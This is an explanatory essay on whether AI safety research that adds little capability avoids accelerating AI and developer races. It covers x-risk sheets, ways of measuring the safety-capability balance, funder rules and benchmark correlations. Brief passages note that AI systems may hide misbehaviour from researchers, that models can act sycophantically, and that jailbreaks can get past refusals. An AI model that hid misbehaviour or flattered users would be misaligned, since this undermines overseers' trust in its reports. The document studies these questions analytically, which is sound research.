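# Does AI research that improves safety more than capability avoid speeding up AI and the race between developers?

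## What does it mean for research to improve safety relative to capability?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues the wrong goal. Some of this research also makes AI systems better at ordinary tasks, or easier to build and sell. This is a problem for people who think AI is already advancing too fast to control, because work they intend as protection may hasten the danger. One proposal is that researchers should measure both effects and favour work that improves safety more than capability. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika introduced the terms for this proposal in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002).

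### Capability, safety, existential risk and races

An AI system's general capabilities are how well it does across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning. A model that writes better programs, passes harder exams and plans a delivery route more cheaply than its predecessor has greater general capabilities, but a program that has only become better at modelling the climate does not. Hendrycks and Mazeika limit the term to typical tasks because of the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no method beats the others on average over every task one could define. "More capable" therefore makes sense only for the kinds of task that people actually set.

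Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring work helps people notice misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour. Alignment work makes the system itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety work deals with the system's surroundings, for instance by building defences against malicious uses of AI. Their running example is anomaly detection, a kind of monitoring. A detector flags an input unlike anything in the model's training data, so that a fail-safe can take over before the model makes a confident mistake.

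Hendrycks and Mazeika tie these areas together with a rough formula from risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use milder chemicals (less hazard), stand far from any town (less exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, alignment mainly lowers the hazard, monitoring the exposure and robustness the vulnerability. Greater capability can lower risk, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures, but it can also raise risk, because the model can do more damage when it acts badly or when someone directs it to. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a quick-witted and knowledgeable agent need not be honest or kind.

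The main harm discussed in this literature is existential risk. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition excludes a global recession, or a world war from which humanity could eventually recover. In his AI example, people build a superintelligence, a system with an enormous intellectual advantage over them, and tell it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody intended harm, but the makers had made solving the problem the system's final goal when it should have been only a means to other ends. Trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe, does not work for existential risks because people would have no chance to try again after a failure.

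A race is competition in which arriving first is worth so much that developers accept more risk to go faster. Suppose that two companies are about to finish powerful models and each would like three more months for testing. Neither would lose its place if both waited, but a company that waited alone would lose the market to the other, so both release early. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading American developers in these terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. States can end up racing for the same reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival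 seemed unacceptable.

### Why some people do not want AI to speed up

The case against speeding up depends on what people could do with the time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up a risky technology, distinguishes two benefits of slow growth. People can learn how dangerous the technology is, and they can reduce the danger, either through laws and institutions that take time to build or through technical work such as AI safety research. The paper's model can represent the second benefit by letting the technology pass from a bad state to a good one at a rate that stays the same or falls as its scale grows. This means that harms may be harder to repair once the technology is widespread.

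*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automating AI research could speed up AI progress while people and institutions respond no faster than before. Safety research might lag too, since safety is harder to measure than capability. If a system hides its misbehaviour, researchers may see an improvement where there is none. On this view, the gap between capability and safety matters more than when any given system arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two racing firms and defines this gap as the distance between the leader's capability and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate.

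Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now advocates slowing down AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He writes that they can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of acceleration does more harm today than it did three years ago. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

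Other people have serious reasons to value speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether and when to undergo dangerous surgery. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the disease kills in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from conditions that a superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if it holds everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, some delay often becomes worthwhile, but usually less than ten years.

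That calculation counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the impersonal standpoint for later work. That standpoint also counts possible future generations, which makes existential risk a central concern. Much of the disagreement over speed comes from this choice of whom to count, because people who give future generations great weight will accept long delays for small reductions in extinction risk that people who put the living first would reject.

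There are also practical arguments for keeping up the pace. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, and that a pause would break the momentum, which developers might never regain. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone. Even Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. People persuaded by these arguments may see a safety result that also speeds up AI as a double gain. Finding safety work that has no effect on speed matters to people who would rather AI did not go faster.

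### From the order of technologies to the effects of a single paper

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He was pessimistic about bans. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But governments and researchers may still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, the policy means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers can build the means of attack. Bostrom considered a development that helps attack and defence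 equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it and so gains an advantage over its enemies.

At the time, Bostrom placed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, rather than using the idea as a reason to hold AI back. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that its early arrival would help with other threats, for example by shortening the period in which destructive nanotechnology exists without adequate defences. Whether the principle favours promoting AI capability or holding it back depends on which risks one thinks are largest and which technology can reduce the others.

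When Hendrycks and Mazeika took up the idea twenty years later, they had to apply it to properties of one technology rather than to separate technologies. A government can fund vaccines while restricting weapons, but safety and capability are properties of the same AI system, and one paper can change both. A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of research aimed at safety. One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is training on human preferences over tasks such as summarising text or writing code. This training may be meant to teach a model what people value, but people prefer smarter answers, so it can also make the model more capable. Truthfulness is another mixed goal because it combines accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and honesty, and accuracy is a capability. Work that improves capability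 can also improve safety. Pretraining, the broad first phase of a model's training, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring.

For this reason, a higher score on a safety test is not enough to show that a method has made AI safer relative to its capability. Suppose, for illustration, that among existing models every two extra points on a capability test come with one extra point on a safety test. A method that adds ten points of capability and five of safety only follows this trend, and ordinary capability research would have brought the same safety gain. A method that adds two points of capability and five of safety gains four more points of safety than the trend predicts. The second method improves what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how safe systems are compared with how capable they are. They ask safety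 researchers to demonstrate such an improvement by reporting measures of both safety and capability.

They also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, and they recommend that cautious researchers follow a stricter standard and avoid adding to general capabilities at all. A method can improve the balance and still fail the stricter standard. On the same invented scale, a method that adds twenty points of capability and fifty of safety improves the balance a lot, but it speeds up AI more than a method that adds two points of capability and five of safety. A researcher who worries mainly about speed has reason to prefer the stricter standard.

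Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some long-term safety problems can't be studied until models are more capable. They reply that many neglected problems can be studied already, and that the rest of the field will supply the capability anyway. But if others will soon supply it, the extra capability that a safety paper adds may also make little difference. They also doubt that a well-meaning team should race to build strong AI first, because a large and lasting lead is hard to count on and the same resources might reduce more risk if spent on safety research. They see capability research as having a mixed effect on safety rather than a simply harmful one, and they want safety researchers to do work with a clearer effect.

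### The argument in four steps

Hendrycks and Mazeika go in one sentence from reporting the two measurements to demonstrating "a reduction in total risk". That step depends on several claims about researchers, companies and governments. To see what they are, suppose a team publishes a better anomaly detector for large AI models, and models fitted with it do no better on ordinary tasks than before.

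The measurement step is the claim that researchers can measure a result's effect on safety separately from its effect on capability. For the detector, they would find that it catches more anomalies while reasoning and coding scores stay the same. This step fails if safety tests mostly measure capability, or if the result improves a capability that nobody tested.

The next step in the argument is that a result that adds little measured capability does little to speed up AI. A result speeds up AI if it makes some level of capability arrive sooner than it would have otherwise. On this reasoning, the detector doesn't help any developer reach the next level sooner, because it teaches models nothing new. The step fails if a result can speed up AI in ways that capability tests miss. For example, an insight might help other researchers build stronger models, or a safeguard might let a company sell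 a product it would otherwise have held back.

The competition step is the claim that a result that does little to speed up AI does not intensify the race. The detector gives no company an advantage over its rivals or a new reason to hurry. This step would fail if a safety method changed the incentive to race without changing anyone's capability. A method could do this by reducing the safety tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe.

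The total-risk step is the conclusion that publishing the result lowers overall risk. If powerful AI arrives no earlier and developers race no harder, the world gets the same systems with one more protection. Publication lets that protection spread, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes other companies' adoption of published safety methods part of his case for building AI at all. The conclusion fails if hardly anyone adopts the method, or if its users cancel the gain through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar worry, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier, but they answer only that the field should be on its guard.

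Publication could still be the right choice if one of the middle steps failed. A detector that brought powerful AI forward by a week might prevent enough accidents to justify the speedup. But its defenders would then have to argue that this benefit outweighs the harm of speeding up AI, and could no longer claim that the detector doesn't speed it up.

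## How can a paper show that it improves safety more than capability?

A research team can try the measurement step on its own work by comparing its method's effects on safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose taking two measurements and filling in a questionnaire about the work's wider effects.

### Three models and two measurements

Suppose a researcher wants to improve on model A's score on a safety test. The researcher could build model B, which scores higher on safety and has the same general capabilities as A, or model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more capable. If the researcher reports only the safety score, B and C may look equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the clearer improvement, because C's extra capability could reduce risk or add to it. They also write that C does not improve the safety-capabilities balance. That is true only if C is no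 safer than ordinary models of the same capability, so the researcher has to know how safe those models are.

To tell B from C, the team first measures how much its method advances the safety goal. One such measure for an anomaly detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The team then measures how the method affects "correlates of general capabilities", which are standard scores that tend to rise as models become more capable. Suggested examples are reward in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

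The second measurement is difficult because Hendrycks and Mazeika want to know whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which depends on everything people might do with it. To answer that fully, a team would have to try to build a stronger model with its own safety method. The scores Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend only cover the models the team tested.

They apply the procedure to anomaly detection by plotting image classifiers' ImageNet accuracy against their skill at detecting anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A method that simply raises accuracy follows this trend, while other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy and so place a classifier above the trend. The plot is good evidence that this kind of safety can improve in image classifiers with little change in capability. It doesn't show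 whether the same holds for reasoning or planning, which ImageNet does not test, or for other safety goals, which researchers have to check across many benchmarks.

### Questions about effects that scores miss

The questionnaire, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call an x-risk sheet, has fifteen questions. Questions 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and questions 11 to 14 by ticking a box or leaving it empty.

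| Question | What the authors must consider | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | It makes the authors argue their case. The simplest case is that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externality |
| 10. Red teaming | A way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risk | It presses authors to look for drawbacks in their own work |
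| 11. General tasks | Whether the work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study | A tick is some evidence of a capabilities externality |
| 12. General goals | Whether the work helps with broad goals such as prediction, efficiency, helpfulness, reasoning or planning | A tick is again some evidence of a capabilities externality |
| 13. General aptitude | Whether people with more cognitive ability or education tend to be better at the skill | A skill that goes with intelligence in people may go with it in AI |
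| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether the safety gain comes with, or results from, a gain in capability | A tick suggests a relatively large capabilities externality |

No single tick is enough to show that a paper improves safety more than capability, and the sheet has no rule for combining ticks into a score. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in sheets for five published papers to show how they would use it.

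One of the five papers introduced a form of adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly changes each picture in the way most likely to make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to classify the changed picture correctly. The method lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that it improves the balance between safety and capability, since it adds security and reduces capability. The same drawbacks count against it on question 8, about competitive pressure, because they give companies a reason not to use it.

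Under question 10, they mention that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve language models. They still leave boxes 11 and 12 empty, because the improvement was a one-off with little room for more and was not part of the original paper. The second reason is weak because a paper can speed up AI through what other people do with its ideas, so excluding their later work defeats much of the question's purpose.

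*Jiminy Cricket* is a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Its makers labelled actions in each game as good or bad and developed an "artificial conscience" that steers an agent away from the bad ones. Most of the games overlapped with an existing collection, so the set gave capability researchers little new to train on. But to finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the makers modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. They admit in their sheet that this "contributes to general capabilities research". Testing the agents' behaviour could not have revealed this effect, because it comes from the modified library.

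Question 12 lists efficiency as a goal, but the box is left empty here too. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who helped make *Jiminy Cricket*, reason that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups, so its counterfactual effect was small. They may well be right, but they don't say how large the speedup was or how many people used it, and researchers could make a similar argument about almost any paper.

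They also helped to write the paper behind their sheet on anomaly detection. The paper's method, Outlier Exposure, trains a detector on many real examples of unusual inputs so that it gets better at spotting kinds it has never seen. The sheet names a possible route to greater capability through active learning, in which a model chooses the training examples it is most unsure about. Better estimates of uncertainty could improve that choice and make training cheaper. They considered the risk small because such active learning was not very powerful and researchers in anomaly detection and active learning had exchanged few ideas. This is a forecast about other people's research, and no test of the detector could have confirmed it at the time.

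Such a sheet makes authors state claims that others can dispute. A critic could check, for example, whether active learning did borrow from anomaly detection. But authors grade their own work and can answer as briefly as they like. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves answer the red-teaming question with "N/A" for a mathematical paper on why ideal agents tend to seek power.

Some later papers include the sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering the internal states of neural networks. Its answer to question 9 is that the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), other researchers answer that they deliberately removed all ideas about AI capabilities from the paper. Neither answer includes a measurement. The first gives a reason to expect little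 capability gain from using the method, while the second describes a decision about what to publish, which readers can't check because they can't see what was removed.

Researchers can also consider capability before they choose a problem. Hendrycks co-wrote a forum post with estimates of how much progress in each area of safety research would help general capabilities. Teaching a model to avoid gaining power, for example, should make it somewhat less capable because it leaves the model fewer options. The post recommends work on honesty over work on truthfulness, which includes accuracy, but warns that even a lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model hides, which people could then use to draw more advanced abilities out of it. Such estimates help a team avoid goals that obviously mix safety with capability, though a particular method can still help capabilities more or less than the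 estimate for its area.

### What counts as "more"

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't give a formula for comparing the two measurements. A ratio, a difference and the no-gain standard they recommend to cautious researchers can favour different methods. The table shows invented results for three methods on tests scored from 0 to 100.

| Invented method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio | Difference |
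|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 12 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| R | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 15 |

Q has the best ratio and R the largest difference. If repeated runs of the capability test vary by about a point, P is the only method with no detectable capability gain, so a cautious researcher would choose P. The ratio is also least reliable for methods like P, whose capability gain is too small to detect. If P's true capability gain is half a point, its ratio is 4 and it ranks first. If the true gain is zero, its ratio is undefined. If P lowers capability, as adversarial training does, its ratio is negative and it ranks last.

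The comparison also depends on the choice of units. Suppose the same capability test is scored from 0 to 1,000. The capability gains become 10, 40 and 100, and the ratios become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25. Every method now seems to add more capability than safety, although the methods haven't changed. The ratios still rank the methods in the same order, but the differences become −8, −28 and −75, which reverses their ranking. "More safety than capability" has no definite meaning until someone decides how many points of capability are worth one point of safety.

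Switching to a nonlinear scale can even change the order of the ratios. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability on such a scale, in "nines", which they define as *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) for a success probability *p*. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Suppose two detectors each add one point of capability, but one raises the share of anomalies caught from 50% to 70% and the other from 99% to 99.9%. The first has a much better ratio in percentage points, where the gains are 20 and 0.9, but the second has the better ratio in nines, where the gains are about 0.22 and 1. Counting nines makes sense when a single failure would be permanent, because each extra nine divides the chance of failure by ten.

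The trend in the anomaly-detection plot offers a way around some of these problems. Let *b* be the number of safety points that ordinary models gain for each extra point of capability. A method's safety gain beyond the trend is then

safety gain − *b* × capability gain.

Rescoring the capability test out of 1,000 makes the capability gain ten times larger and *b* ten times smaller, so the result stays the same. With *b* = 2.5, the results for P, Q and R are −0.5, 2 and 0, so only Q improves the balance. With *b* = 0.5, they are 1.5, 10 and 20, so all three improve it, and R improves it most. Whether a method improves the balance can therefore depend on which ordinary models the team uses to estimate the trend. R fails the no-gain standard whatever the trend is, because it adds ten points of capability.

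Researchers at Google DeepMind set a different aim in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) safe. They expect many safer designs to perform worse. For instance, an agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read may be slower. They want to "expand the Pareto frontier", the set of designs that nobody can make safer without losing performance, or better performing without losing safety. For the design choices they discuss, this usually means making a safe design perform better so that developers give up less performance by using it. "Performance" can mean cost, speed, reasoning ability or anything else that trades off against safety, and they want to measure the tradeoff under conditions as close as possible to real use. A developer would learn more about how much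 a safeguard reduces performance from such a measurement than from ImageNet accuracy.

Read strictly, the no-gain standard rules out making a safe design perform better, but whether there is a real conflict depends on the baseline. Suppose the best unsafe design scores 80 on a capability test and the safe one scores 60. If researchers raise the safe design to 75, it gains 15 points, but the most capable system anyone can build still scores 80. Hendrycks and Mazeika must accept some such gains, since they also encourage researchers to reduce the capability lost to safety features. The technique becomes a problem if it also improves the unsafe design, say from 80 to 90.

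The DeepMind researchers welcome some design choices that improve both safety and performance. Their example is the "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The written reasoning improves the model's performance and makes it easier to oversee. This is model C in the earlier comparison. Someone who wants AI to slow down would see its performance gain as a drawback.

### Objections to avoiding capability gains

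Some safety researchers say they need more capable models for certain problems, and Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that others will build those models anyway. Both sides can find support in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. According to the agenda, most work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors has been theoretical, but models are now becoming strong enough for meaningful experiments. The experiments had to wait for stronger models, as those safety researchers would expect, but developers went on to build them, which fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply.

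Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt that well-meaning teams should race ahead. Their six questions on the balance between safety and capability all concern what the work does, with no exception for good motives.

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that safety work might create a false sense of security, but that this was mostly a worry for the future because many companies had no credible safety effort. Their example was Google Brain, which had no safety research team. That example is now out of date, because Google Brain has become part of Google DeepMind, whose 2025 plan covers training, monitoring, security and interpretability. The two measurements would not reveal false confidence, but an honest answer to question 10 might. On their sheet for a method that finds hidden malicious behaviour in neural networks, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that reliable detection could make militaries trust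 AI more and so make them more likely to use it in weapons. They judge that the benefits outweigh this risk.

### Did funders and later papers adopt the test?

Researchers would have a stronger reason to follow a funder's rule than to fill in a voluntary sheet, because ignoring the rule could cost them funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried a partial version of such a rule in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals run with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call offered $20 million over two years and excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving standard performance measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

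*$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that the grant call excluded research with high capabilities externalities. The actual rule was narrower and excluded projects that make a model safer just by making it more accurate. A tool that improves safety directly, rather than through better performance scores, could still qualify even if it had a large capabilities externality because it also helped other people build stronger models.

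The criteria for reviewers didn't close this gap. NSF asked applicants to describe the system's components, explain and justify a safety plan, and validate it rigorously, but not to measure effects on capability. It also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, so adversarial training, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had presented as clearly improving the balance between safety and capability, would probably have been ineligible.

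The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between people, machines and organisations, uses a relative standard. It wants faster progress on abilities that reliably help cooperation than on abilities that people or AI systems could also use to do harm. For example, an agent that understands others better can cooperate with them or deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The standard compares helpful capabilities with dual-use ones, so an agent's general skill at coding or mathematics would not directly count. The foundation's description of the standard does not include a way to score either side.

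In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org in a call for work on the risks of many interacting AI agents. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers grants of up to $1 million. The foundation's accompanying list of exclusions, *Out-of-Scope Topics*, rules out projects whose main contribution is better performance at a task and whose safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc". This makes it harder for applicants to relabel capability research as safety research. But reviewers are judging a project's main purpose, and a project with a sincere safety purpose could still add a lot of capability. The published selection criteria include scientific quality, likely impact and whether companies would do the work anyway, but not a measured effect on capability.

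Schmidt Sciences asks in its agenda whether the concepts inside a model that matter for safety are separate from its capabilities. It also asks whether giving AI systems richer models of the world makes them more robust or mainly makes them better at getting around constraints. Good answers would help researchers predict which safety methods are likely to have large capabilities externalities before anyone builds them.

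*SafeWork-R1* (2025) does report safety and general benchmarks together, but it aims for safety and capability to advance together, a principle it calls the "AI-45° Law". The paper starts from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model that handles text and images, and reports that its version is both safer and more capable. This is the same result as model C, presented as the ideal. The 45° angle also depends on the choice of units, since stretching one axis of a plot changes the angle of a line.

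*SafeWork-R1* shows that researchers can measure both effects without accepting Hendrycks and Mazeika's goal, though one paper can't show how common it has become to report both. To judge whether the model improved the balance between safety and capability, a reader would still have to compare it with others of similar capability. A reader who mainly wants AI to slow down could look only at the general benchmarks, because the gain that the paper presents as a success is, for that reader, a reason for concern.

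## Do safety benchmarks measure something other than capability?

The measurement step needs safety tests whose scores don't simply rise whenever a model becomes more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) for this problem. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model and announce its better score on a truthfulness test as progress on safety.

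### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues first computed a capability score for each model. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 1.5 then means one and a half standard deviations above the average model. They combined the columns into one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. A model's value for this sum, called the first principal component, is its capability score.

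Suppose, for illustration, that many models take tests in coding, reasoning and puzzles. Coding and reasoning scores have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, but puzzle scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with either. The method gives coding and reasoning a weight of 2/3 each and puzzles a weight of 1/3, because puzzle scores reveal less about how a model does elsewhere. The weighted sum has a variance of 1.8. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the component explains 60% of it. Four of these invented models might look like this:

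| Model | Coding | Reasoning | Puzzles | Capability score | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 71 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 78 |
| C | −0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 60 |
| D | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 52 |

Model A's capability score is 2/3 × 1.5 + 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.3 = 1.7.

The last step is to compare the capability scores with the scores on a safety test. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the table, A and B swap places while C and D keep theirs, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

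The real table had 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which have had only the broad first phase of training, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on recent frontier models and found that the first component explained 79.4%. So a single score is still a fair summary of general capabilities, but it misses a fifth or more of the variation. A safety method that improved one unusual skill could leave the score almost unchanged.

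### Which safety scores rise with capability

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another among chat models. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

| As capability rises, safety scores | Area | Benchmark | Correlation |
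|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Rise | Alignment with people's preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Rise | Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Rise | Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Rise | Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Rise | Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Show no strong relation | Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
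| Show no strong relation | Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Show no strong relation | Robustness to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Fall | Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Fall | Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | −66.8% |
| Fall | Lack of dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The alignment tests record which answers people like, or which ones an AI judge predicts they will like, so they reward competence. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations in everyday situations, which mostly requires understanding. MACHIAVELLI instead records what an agent does in text adventures, and the sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the user's opinion. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on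 this distinction without measuring. The problem affects their own past work no less than other people's. Hendrycks helped to make ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which scores have a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image accuracy.

The way researchers score a test can affect its correlation with capability as much as the test's subject does. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When models write their own answers and a judge scores only whether they are true, the correlation with capability is 32.8%. It rises to 72.9% when the answers must also be informative, because a weak model can no longer do well by declining to comment.

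Calibration shows the same thing more exactly. For these rows, Ren and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, instead of with the capability score. If *c* is the confidence a model states and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as *p* rises above 0.5. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that states 90% and is right 90% of the time, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. The RMS calibration error leaves out the second term, which mostly removes the effect of accuracy.

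Whether more capable models are more robust also depends on the test. ANLI consists of text puzzles that people wrote to fool language models from around 2019, and newer models mostly solve them. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and the more capable chat models did slightly worse against them. The result for dangerous knowledge is less surprising. WMDP asks questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone build a weapon, and a model loses points for answering correctly, so a knowledgeable model will do badly unless its developer has removed that knowledge.

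### Working on problems that scale does not solve

Ren and colleagues conclude from these numbers that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse in stronger models. Developers will go on making models more capable, mainly by using more computing power. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, that property will probably improve without help from safety researchers. This supports the argument in four steps, because work on a property that would improve anyway makes little difference to safety and may well add capability.

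The conclusion depends heavily on whether the benchmark captures a real safety property. A high correlation between MT-Bench scores and capability could mean that capable models are better aligned, or that MT-Bench is a poor test of alignment. Ren and colleagues accept the second possibility when they say that current alignment benchmarks miss dangerous edge cases. In that case, researchers should build a better test rather than leave the subject alone. A safety property can also improve with scale but not by enough. If larger models resist 95% of attacks where smaller ones resisted 80%, an attacker who can try a hundred times will almost certainly still get through.

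They also conclude that alignment theory, by which they mean abstract arguments about what advanced AI will need, is a counterproductive guide to experimental work. Their evidence is that similar verbal arguments supported ANLI and jailbreak tests, which had very different correlations with capability. This is a good reason to measure the correlations, but it doesn't show that the theorists were wrong about future systems, since none of these benchmarks tested such systems.

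### Developers' choices and what correlations can show

Correlations across released models also reflect what developers did to those models. If developers put more safety training into each new, more capable generation, safety and capability scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's negative correlation with capability would shrink or even turn positive, although its questions would be the same. A researcher could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include.

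Base models partly test this objection, because developers add most safety training after the base model is trained. The correlation with capability for ETHICS was 70.3% among base models and 82.2% among chat models, and for TruthfulQA it was 69.7% and 81.2%. Later safety training can't explain most of a correlation that already exists in base models, so the objection has limited force against these two results.

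This objection is stronger against the results on refusing harmful requests. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with capability among base models but only −31.4% among chat models. For harmful requests with no trick in the prompt, the figures were −65.5% and −18.2%. Further training by developers seems to have weakened a strong tendency for more capable models to produce more harmful material. The weak correlation among chat models therefore partly reflects how much effort developers made, and it could change if that effort changed. The figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as new training techniques come into use.

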